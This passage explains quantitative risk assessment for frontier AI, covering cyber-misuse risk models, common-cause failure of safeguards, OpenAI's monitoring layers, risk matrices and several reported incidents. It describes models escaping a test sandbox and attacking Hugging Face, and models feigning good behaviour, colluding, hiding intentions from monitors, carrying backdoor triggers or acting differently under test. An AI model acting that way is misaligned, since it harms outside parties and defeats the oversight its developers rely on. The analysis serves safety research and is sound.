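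"Propagation" covers any mechanism that carries a risk from one step to the next or increases it, and the framework includes a catalogue of these mechanisms. In another example, a model makes slightly biased medical diagnoses. The small harms accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors change their practice to suit the tools, until a whole group of patients gets worse care. Standard tests of the model would not show the size of that harm.

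To estimate how likely a pathway is, assessors split it into steps and judge each one on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. In its simplest form:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The evidence varies greatly from step to step. Testers can plant documents themselves and count how often the assistant obeys them. If the testers get past a filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor can use that figure as partial evidence, after considering how closely the test resembles real conditions. But the assessor can't measure in a laboratory how many people will want to plant such documents next year, and has to use judgement instead.

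### Scales, uncertainty and the workbook

Assessors record their estimates in bands. Severity has six bands, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Likelihood has nine bands, defined as odds within a fixed period. The top band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the bottom one contains anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. The seven bands in between span eleven factors of ten, so some are wider than a factor of ten. Bands prevent false precision, but they can hide large changes in risk within a single band.

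For every pathway, assessors must write down their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, known biases and how much the result would change if an important assumption were different. When members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and make new estimates. If they still disagree, the team keeps the highest estimate that someone can justify, to avoid understating the risk.

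Organisations do all of this in a spreadsheet workbook, which was an early version in initial user testing when the paper appeared. An organisation first chooses how thorough its assessment will be. The lightest assessments cover only broad groups of aspects, while the deepest cover each aspect separately and add interactions and propagation. The workbook combines each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9 and produces three documents. A report card gives the risk level for each group of aspects and for six kinds of damage to society, such as failing infrastructure or a breakdown of government. A matrix shows the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. A log records every scenario with the reasons for its rating.

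The report card shows the maximum risk level, not a sum or an average, so that one terrible scenario does not disappear among many mild ones. However, a model with one scenario at level 6 gets the same headline risk level as a model with fifty, although the second is probably much more dangerous. Readers have to look at the matrix to see the difference. The workbook also contains no acceptance criterion, so someone must still decide which risk level is too high.

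### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

SaferAI's approach starts from the criticism that developers mostly measure what a model can do and treat the score as a measure of risk. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The score doesn't measure who would attack, whom they would target or how much damage would follow. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), no existing cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to a concrete threat such as autonomous ransomware.

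Murray and colleagues tried to fill this gap, using the general procedure from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They combined types of attacker, target and method, discarded combinations that were unrealistic, near-duplicates or unlikely to benefit from AI, and kept nine scenarios. These range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 using phishing to divert invoice payments, to a leading state conducting espionage. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

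Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage in dollars per year:

$$\text{risk} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK's 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. If $s_i$ is success at step $i$ and $B$ is the AI's benchmark score, then

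$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

The team first estimated all these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. These estimates drew on police and industry data, past cases and a review by one expert per model. The increase above this baseline is the marginal risk of AI.

Experts then translated benchmark scores into new values for the factors. The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. For each factor, an expert imagined an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and estimated how the factor would change. The ransomware model for small companies has ten factors, and the team chose five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert faced about 50 questions. Each answer gave a best guess, the lowest and highest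 plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and answered again.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Because the process takes weeks or months, they completed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

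To combine the estimates, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible damage.

### What the cyber models found

The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when the leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a future AI able to solve the hardest tasks in both. At the 2025 level, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for amateur phishing. At the future level, it was significantly higher still. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and no single one of the four factors drove the increase across all scenarios.

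In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the expected damage. The simulated experts had reasoned that current tools would hinder a skilled attacker. But a skilled attacker can choose not to use a tool that doesn't help, so these results probably reflect a fault in the estimates. One fault that Murray and colleagues identify is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which cut off the extreme values and lowered the average.

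The ransomware scenario for small companies allows a direct comparison of human and language model estimates. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so if all three were 70% too low, the total would be about 37 times too low. In practice, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The other eight scenarios are therefore hard to rely on, because they have no human estimates for comparison.

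The human estimates aren't a firm standard either. A well-calibrated expert whose view is far from the group's should give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged only 0.38, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across individual experts. One expert, apparently without noticing, estimated that an attacker with AI would do three times worse than the baseline on one factor.

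Murray and colleagues report their ranges as the middle half of the distribution. For the human estimates of total risk, the average was above that range because a small share of very bad outcomes raised it. A regulator who limited average damage and one who limited typical damage could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same risk model. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

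Two simplifications push the estimates upward. The risk models leave out any new defences that companies might adopt in response, and they assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that determined users could still get around the safeguards of frontier models. In the illustrative example, assuming that the AI model's safeguard and the account checks always fail raises the frequency of successful attacks a hundredfold, from 1.5 in 10,000 years to 1.5 in 100 years.

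### Can AI supply fixed guarantees?

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees with probability estimates. The guarantees cover events that society will not accept. Engineers specify such an event and show that the system withstands it, however unlikely it is. For example, a reactor's emergency cooling has to cope with a break in the largest pipe. Probability estimates cover the rest of the risks. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for advanced AI.

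Tests cannot prove that a model is unable to do something, such as design a pathogen, because they set only a lower bound on its ability. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to give a pathway a very low likelihood when there is good evidence that the model lacks a necessary skill, but this is still an estimate.

Another candidate is a guarantee that a model will never do the harmful things it is able to do. Engineers can prove this kind of claim about a simple control circuit because they know its design. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no comparable account of how a model works, and that attempts to work one out from the finished system have had limited success so far. Good behaviour in a laboratory also doesn't prove that a model will behave well elsewhere.

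Guarantees about a model's surroundings are more realistic. A computer with no network connection cannot send data over the internet, whatever the model running on it does. Such isolation could be useful during training or restricted internal work, although staff could still carry information out. It is little use for a public release, which requires connecting the model to outside users, and no use once a developer has published the weights.

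Developers can currently give fixed guarantees about some of the equipment around a model but not about the model's behaviour. Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, developers have to rely on probability estimates alone for even the worst events, which the other five industries do not have to do.

### The missing inputs

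Joe Rogero, the former ExxonMobil assessor who wrote the essay for MIRI, doubts that the estimates can be relied on much. Safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure records and detailed causal models of their plants, whereas "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks", he writes. He considers it close to impossible to predict a model's abilities before it exists, and expects traditional methods to mostly fail when applied to the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. Rogero has worked on these methods himself, as a co-author of Wisakanto and colleagues' framework and a reviewer of Murray and colleagues' work.

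He also worries that the few inputs available may get worse. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that nobody notices until they need it. Some tests give a model an incentive to deceive its developers. Training the model to pass these tests may teach it to conceal deception instead of avoiding it. An evident failure would then become a hidden one, and an assessor would enter a reassuring test result into the calculation.

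The cyber models support much of his complaint, even though cybercrime is one of the better-documented areas. Attackers don't publish their failures, many victims don't disclose attacks, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. No data connect a benchmark score to actual damage. Researchers could measure the connection by comparing attackers with and without AI, but such studies are expensive, nobody can run a realistic one with a state's spies as subjects, and none can cover a model that doesn't exist yet.

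Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues reply that a structured estimate at least exposes its assumptions, whereas the alternative is usually a vague statement that some harm is "plausible" or an unexamined intuition. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing numbers because they let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two reviewers of the illustrative example might accept every safeguard's failure rate but disagree about whether to expect 0.3 attempts a year or 3. They would then know what to investigate, and that their disagreement changes the result by a factor of ten.

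This is a good reason to make the estimates, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the resulting risk levels will be imprecise and that another team may not reproduce them. The benefit also depends on outsiders being able to check the assumptions, which they struggled to do with Rasmussen's study.

As the reviewers of Rasmussen's study argued, expert judgement deserves more trust on familiar steps than on unfamiliar ones. A cybersecurity expert has seen many criminals break into small companies, but none using an AI more capable than any yet built. Murray and colleagues' study fits this pattern, since the experts' estimates of the number of attackers and the damage spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder.

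## Redundant safeguards and whether they fail together

The illustrative event tree gave 1.5 successful attacks in 10,000 years because it multiplied the failure probabilities of three safeguards as if they failed independently. Safeguards that the same people design, run and test often share weaknesses that can make them fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the flooding of the backup generators at Fukushima is an example.

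### Redundancy, diversity and defence in depth

Redundancy means having several safeguards for one job, such as two diesel generators where one would be enough. It works well against random faults, because two fuel pumps rarely wear out in the same week. But a flood, a delivery of bad fuel or an error in the maintenance manual can stop both generators.

Diversity means using different kinds of safeguard. A plant with backup generators might add batteries, which need no fuel. This usually costs more, since staff have to maintain two kinds of equipment, and the same event may still disable both. Batteries in the same basement as the generators would flood with them.

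Defence in depth means placing safeguards at successive stages of an accident to prevent it, detect it, contain it and limit the harm. For a frontier model, training it to refuse dangerous requests is prevention, monitoring its activity is detection, and running it on an isolated computer is containment. A hospital's backup files limit the harm from a successful attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses similar categories, including training for good behaviour, detection and intervention, and access control.

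*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes defence in depth with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Dung and Mai observe that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, used to look for one extremely dependable technique but now mostly expect to combine several imperfect ones.

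### No single failure may cause the accident

Designers of nuclear plants and airliners commonly follow a rule that no single failure may cause an accident. They assume one component fails at the worst possible moment, check that the rest of the system still prevents an accident, and repeat this for each component. The rule requires no probabilities, so engineers can apply it without failure data.

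According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has designed the network controls around its riskier research so that one compromised program or supporting service does not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks.

The result of such a check depends on what counts as one failure. An analyst who considers only the loss of each generator in turn will approve a plant with both generators in the basement, even though a single flood could disable both. Hidden faults can also defeat the rule, because a system that can survive any one failure may be a single fault away from an accident if something else has already broken unnoticed. Operators therefore have to test safeguards regularly, including those they rarely use.

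### The beta-factor model

Dung and Mai use arithmetic to show how much the benefit of redundancy depends on safeguards failing independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, that probability is still 0.1, ten times the risk of relying on a single technique that fails with probability 0.01.

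Most real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes. Engineers often use the beta-factor model to allow for this. Suppose each of two safeguards fails with probability $q$, and a share $b$ of its failures comes from causes that disable both. (Engineers usually write the share as the Greek letter beta.) Both safeguards can fail because of a shared cause, which has probability $bq$. They can also fail separately, each with probability $(1-b)q$, and since these failures are independent, the analyst multiplies them. Adding the two routes gives:

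$$P(\text{both fail}) = bq + ((1-b)q)^2$$

In the illustrative example, $q$ is 0.1 for both the AI model's own safeguard and the developer's account checks. If only these two overlap and the other numbers stay the same, the results are:

| Share of failures in common ($b$) | Probability that both fail | Successful attacks in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0181 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 | 7.9 |
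| 1 | 0.1 | 15 |

An overlap of only 10% nearly doubles the frequency of attacks. Each safeguard's failure probability is 0.1 in every row, so a developer who tests the safeguards one at a time will learn nothing about the overlap.

Adding more safeguards with the same weakness soon stops helping. With $n$ of them, the formula becomes $bq + ((1-b)q)^n$. The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first doesn't change, so the probability of joint failure can't fall below $bq$. At an overlap of 0.1, $bq$ is 0.01. A third safeguard lowers the probability from 0.0181 to about 0.0107, and a fourth to about 0.0101, whereas four independent safeguards would reach 0.0001. Adding one unrelated safeguard to the first two would help more, even if it failed half the time, because it would halve 0.0181 to about 0.009.

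Ignoring the overlap matters most when safeguards are very reliable. With $q = 0.1$ and $b = 0.1$, an assessor who assumes independence understates joint failure by a factor of less than two. With $q = 0.001$ and the same $b$, the factor is about 100. In the *Reactor Safety Study*, allowing for one failure in a hundred being shared raised the estimate of joint failure for three control rods a millionfold.

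Safeguards with no parts in common can still fail together when some attackers are better than others. Suppose one group in ten is highly skilled and beats each safeguard 55% of the time, while the rest succeed 5% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time on average. But more than half of the groups that beat the first safeguard are highly skilled, and those groups have a 55% chance of beating the second. Both fail in 3.25% of attempts, about as often as if 27% of each safeguard's failures had a shared cause. An assessor of AI misuse should therefore expect even well-separated safeguards to fail together more often than independent ones would.

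### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai looked for this kind of overlap in seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and believed they were the first to study the question directly. The techniques are:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.
- AI feedback: another AI system does the rating, using rules that people wrote.
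- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker systems, then uses the combined results to train a stronger system.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
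- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

Dung and Mai then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| The technique costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
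| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering; iterated amplification unclear |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI and iterated amplification unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour generally | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
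| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Two of the entries for iterated amplification are unclear because Dung and Mai contradict themselves. According to their summary table, neither feigned good behaviour nor collusion is a danger for this technique, but in the text they describe both as dangers.

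Human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion. These three techniques are the cheapest and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but because their weaknesses overlap, a developer who uses all three may be less well protected than one would expect from three safeguards. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition to which both are clearly vulnerable is the last of the seven. But Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained with debate.

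They cite some experimental support for their concern. In work from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against deliberate attacks did not reliably remove the trigger, even in combination.

The table rests on argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They count a condition as a weakness if it brings a "non-negligible" chance of failure, but they don't estimate that chance or how likely the condition is, so nobody can calculate $b$ from the table. The table also leaves out monitoring and other protections outside training, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work so differently.

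Their most practical conclusion is that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its weaknesses are unusual. The beta-factor model supports this. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that fails with probability 0.1. Adding a second that is equally reliable but shares half its failures with the first gives a joint failure probability of 0.0525. Adding an independent one that fails twice as often gives 0.02.

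### What OpenAI's four layers have in common

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company uses four layers of safeguards on its models. Alignment training makes a model less likely to do harm. Sandboxing confines it to a closed environment. Blocking safeguards stop particular outputs or actions, and monitoring checks for problems so that someone can intervene. These layers are more diverse than seven ways of training a model.

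The layers don't all apply equally at every stage, however. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, reports that OpenAI keeps models in training off the live internet, behind several boundaries. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, workplace messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and monitoring. An assessor who applied the sandbox's failure rate in training to internal use would overstate the protection, because the sandbox no longer fully applies.

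AI models do much of the monitoring of other AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated stages before a human responds. Simple detectors first check patterns in the monitored model's internal activity. Another model then reviews the monitored model's recent reasoning and actions. An agent investigates anything suspicious, and a further automated investigation follows. If the reviewing model learned from data and feedback similar to the monitored model's, both may have the same blind spot.

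The detectors of internal activity provide some diversity, since they don't depend on a reviewer's reading of the text. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* notes that training runs for frontier models skip the detectors, because they are so sensitive, and go straight to the AI reviewer. For other activity, OpenAI sends the next stage a random 5% of what the detectors don't flag, which is a sensible check on what they miss.

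Training can also weaken monitoring. If a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a bad intention, the model may learn to stop writing such intentions down. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends withholding the model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

In August, OpenAI also said that it expected models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Human staff could hardly keep up otherwise. But a flaw shared by those models could affect the sandbox, the monitor and the model inside the sandbox at once.

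Tests are another link between safeguards, because developers use them to estimate how reliable each layer is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which could make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. This can make several estimates wrong in the same direction, though it doesn't make the safeguards themselves fail together. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with observations of real use and with AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. In one of its studies, models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use, so the tests retain some value.

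The same company also chooses, builds and checks all four layers, so a mistaken assumption or pressure to release on time can affect all of them. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether the safeguards would detect a model working covertly against its developers. The outside organisations may notice what employees overlook, although they will work mostly from material OpenAI provides.

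### Eleven months with two safeguards off

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap the company disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors evaluate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

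One setting, which Anthropic intended only for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations left no record and reached no reviewer. An assessor looking at a diagram of the system could have counted blocking as prevention and logging as detection and multiplied their failure probabilities, even though $b$ was 1 for this cause of failure.

Losing the log also helped hide the loss of blocking. In the terms Joe Rogero borrows from reliability engineering, an evident failure became a hidden one. Testing the blocking on Anthropic's ordinary service would not have revealed the fault, because the setting affected only certain platforms. On those platforms, the probability that blocking would fail was 1, whatever failure rate testers had measured elsewhere. A monthly test on every route into the models would probably have found the fault within weeks.

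The setting did not affect a third safeguard, the vetting of contractors by outside vendors. But according to Clubic, a French technology site, many vendors could not screen out even low-level malicious actors. Anthropic itself thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026. The vetting was independent of the other two safeguards but too weak to make up for their absence.

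Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during the gap. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety tests. Employees read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that nothing obvious went wrong, but the search depended on one model's ability to recognise dangerous biology. Reviewing a random sample of the transcripts it had not marked, like the 5% sample in OpenAI's monitoring, would have tested that ability.

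Anthropic's previous risk report, published while the gap was still open, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Even a careful calculation of safeguard failures would have missed them, because they were outside the system boundary. The company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is reasonable and applies to other developers too.

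OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that responds to its own failure in the opposite way. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that it can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Control Room must approve every request to a model in a research job, and if it breaks down, requests are refused, which engineers call failing closed. It is also separate from the code of individual research projects, which changes too often to be a good place for a critical safeguard. Failing closed does not help if Control Room keeps running but wrongly approves requests.

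### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts how the models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the breach to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited.

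Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails before the test began. This is understandable in a test of hacking ability, since testers learn little about that ability from a model that refuses to attack anything. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its monitoring at the time did not cover all work in which models used tools. Safety therefore depended heavily on the sandbox, which failed.

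Rasmussen's team had to allow for reactor equipment that was out of service during tests and maintenance. An assessor of AI also has to allow for missing safeguards, particularly because developers remove them in the tests that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. A failure probability of 0.1 for a guardrail applies only while the guardrail is switched on.

A security manager argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that shared infrastructure was another weakness. When supposedly separate environments use the same service, it can connect them in ways their designers did not intend. After the incident, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable. IT之家 reports that the company also concluded it could not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and added further layers of isolation. It paused some training while it made changes.

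The incident also shows why an assessor can't treat a sandbox's failure rate as a fixed property of the sandbox. A model that is better at hacking is more likely to escape and can do more damage once it has, so any risk calculation has to vary the probability of containment failure and the severity of harm together.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI built the system after studying the incident.

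In a more persuasive live case from September, detection still worked after containment failed. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

### Estimating the overlap

Nuclear engineers can estimate $b$ from maintenance records by counting how many failures disabled more than one component. AI developers have few such records. If they relied only on well-known incidents, their estimate would be too high, because an incident is more likely to become well known when several safeguards have failed. They would also have to count cases in which one safeguard failed and another worked, as in September.

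They could also measure the overlap in tests by recording how often testers who beat one safeguard also beat the next. In the illustrative example, that rate would be 10% if the safeguards were independent, about 18% if $b$ were 0.1, and about 53% if it were 0.5. A few dozen attempts that got past the first safeguard would be enough to detect a large overlap. Telling 18% from 10% with reasonable confidence would take about 130 such attempts, or about 1,300 in total, because only one attempt in ten gets past the first safeguard. The result would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

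Without such measurements, an assessor can give a range instead of choosing a value for $b$. In the example, the range is 1.5 to 15 successful attacks in 10,000 years. A decision-maker whose limit lies between those figures cannot yet tell whether the system meets it.

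## Risk matrices and their extension to catastrophic harm

An assessor who has estimated the frequency of the illustrative attack usually compares it with the many other scenarios using a risk matrix. This is a table with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other, and each cell gives the rank of the risks that fall in it. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists its common uses as describing the risk from a hazard, ranking risks to propose actions, justifying a proposal, and showing how far a safeguard has lowered the residual risk.

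### The American military standard

A widely used matrix comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that engineers know as MIL-STD-882E. For each hazard, engineers first choose one of four severity categories:

| Category | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
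| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working days | Less than $100,000 |

There are also criteria for environmental damage. Meeting any one criterion is enough, so a fault that could destroy a $10 million aircraft without hurting anyone is Catastrophic.

The engineers then choose a probability level. The official definitions are verbal ("Remote" means unlikely but possible in the life of an item), but an appendix gives example numbers. With those numbers, the matrix looks like this:

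| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

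A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment can't bring a hazard to this level.

Someone with the right authority must accept the risk before the system exposes people to it. Under the department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks, a more senior programme executive officer accepts Serious risks, and the service's acquisition executive accepts High risks. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree to any Serious or High risk. A risk at any level can be accepted, but a higher level requires a more senior person to take responsibility for it.

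The standard deals with accidents, but its table can also be used to rate the illustrative attack. An attack that could kill 50 or more people is Catastrophic, and a frequency of 1.5 successes in 10,000 years is Remote, so the risk is Serious. If the model's safeguard and the account checks always failed together, the frequency would be 15 in 10,000 years, which is Occasional, and the risk would be High.

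The rank also depends on the exposure that engineers choose, such as one flight hour, one missile firing, or the life of one item. Suppose each aircraft has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal fault during its life. That probability is Remote, but a fleet of 1,000 has about a 39% chance of at least one such fault, which is Frequent. The Department of Defense therefore tells engineers to define the size of the fleet. A developer could make almost any risk look Improbable by stating the probability of harm per conversation with a model instead of per year.

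The probability bands were chosen fairly casually. According to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose the numbers for earlier editions of the standard. It had too few levels to lower the probability tenfold at each step, so it jumped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, a figure from munitions work that had seemed "unapproachable". Later NDIA slides confirm that the 2012 edition kept the same values. By 2024, according to NDIA, reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard and were considering a successor. But the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to the standard's table in its rules for a test centre.

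### What a matrix hides

The best-known criticisms of risk matrices come from risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* According to a 2018 summary by risk management writer Julian Talbot, Cox found that matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

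The illustrative attack shows how one cell of a risk matrix can hold very different risks. The attack succeeds 1.5 times in 10,000 years if the safeguards fail independently, and 7.9 times if half of the failures are in common. Both figures fall in a band from 1 to 10 in 10,000 years. A developer who eliminated the common failures would prevent four-fifths of the successful attacks without changing the rank. The military standard's Remote band is a hundred times wider, so even a much larger improvement could leave the rank unchanged.

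A risk matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose every band covers a factor of ten. One hazard would kill 11 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 1,000. Another would kill 90 and has a yearly probability of 9 in 10,000. Both are in the band for 10 to 100 deaths, but the first ranks higher because it is in a higher likelihood band. Its expected deaths are 0.012 a year, about a seventh of the second hazard's 0.081.

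The military matrix allows much larger reversals. It rates a 2-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million as Serious, though the expected loss is $20. A 9-in-10,000 chance of losing $9 million is only Medium, though the expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much.

Matrices do worst when frequent harms are mild and rare ones severe. Ranking hazards at random would then be better than using the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's article, and this pattern is quite common. A small invented matrix shows how it happens. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with one boundary at 0.5. A hazard is Low if it is under 0.5 on both scales, High if it is over 0.5 on both, and Medium otherwise. Suppose that likelihood falls steadily as severity rises, so that $p = 0.75 - s$. Three hazards on that line are:

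| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Rank | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Moderate on both | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare and severe | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every Low hazard on this line is a larger risk than every Medium one. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger risk from a Low and a Medium hazard would therefore always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

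The reversal is rarely so complete, but its cause affects risk matrices generally. Matrices are good at identifying hazards that are high in both likelihood and severity, or low in both. When likelihood falls as severity rises, few hazards are of either kind, and a hazard's rank depends mostly on which side of a category boundary it falls. Frontier AI probably fits this pattern, since AI-assisted fraud is common and mostly limited in scale, while an AI-assisted pandemic would be rare and enormous.

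### What matrices are still good for

Julian Talbot accepts that inexperienced or biased people can get misleading ratings from a matrix, but he finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. Others argue that qualitative ranking is simpler, more transparent and needs less data, so officials are more likely to use it in a crisis. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* reports this argument but rejects it as a reason to rely mainly on qualitative rankings. One objection is that these rankings can hide that one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

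Cox's minimum requirement for a risk matrix, which he called weak consistency, is that every risk in the top rank should be larger than every risk in the bottom rank. The military matrix meets this requirement when risk is measured as expected monetary loss, which is at least $10,000 for a High risk and under $1,000 for a Low one. So the matrix can separate hazards that need urgent attention from those that hardly matter, though it is unreliable for neighbouring ranks. It is good enough for deciding which scenarios deserve a detailed event tree, but too coarse for judging a risk close to a limit.

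### One death and eight billion

The military standard's Catastrophic category starts at one death and has no upper limit, so the matrix can give a lower rating to a risk with far more expected deaths. A 1 in 500 chance each year that a worker dies in an accident is rated High, with 0.002 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 2 million chance each year that everyone on Earth dies is rated only Medium, so a programme manager could accept it, although expected deaths are 4,000 a year.

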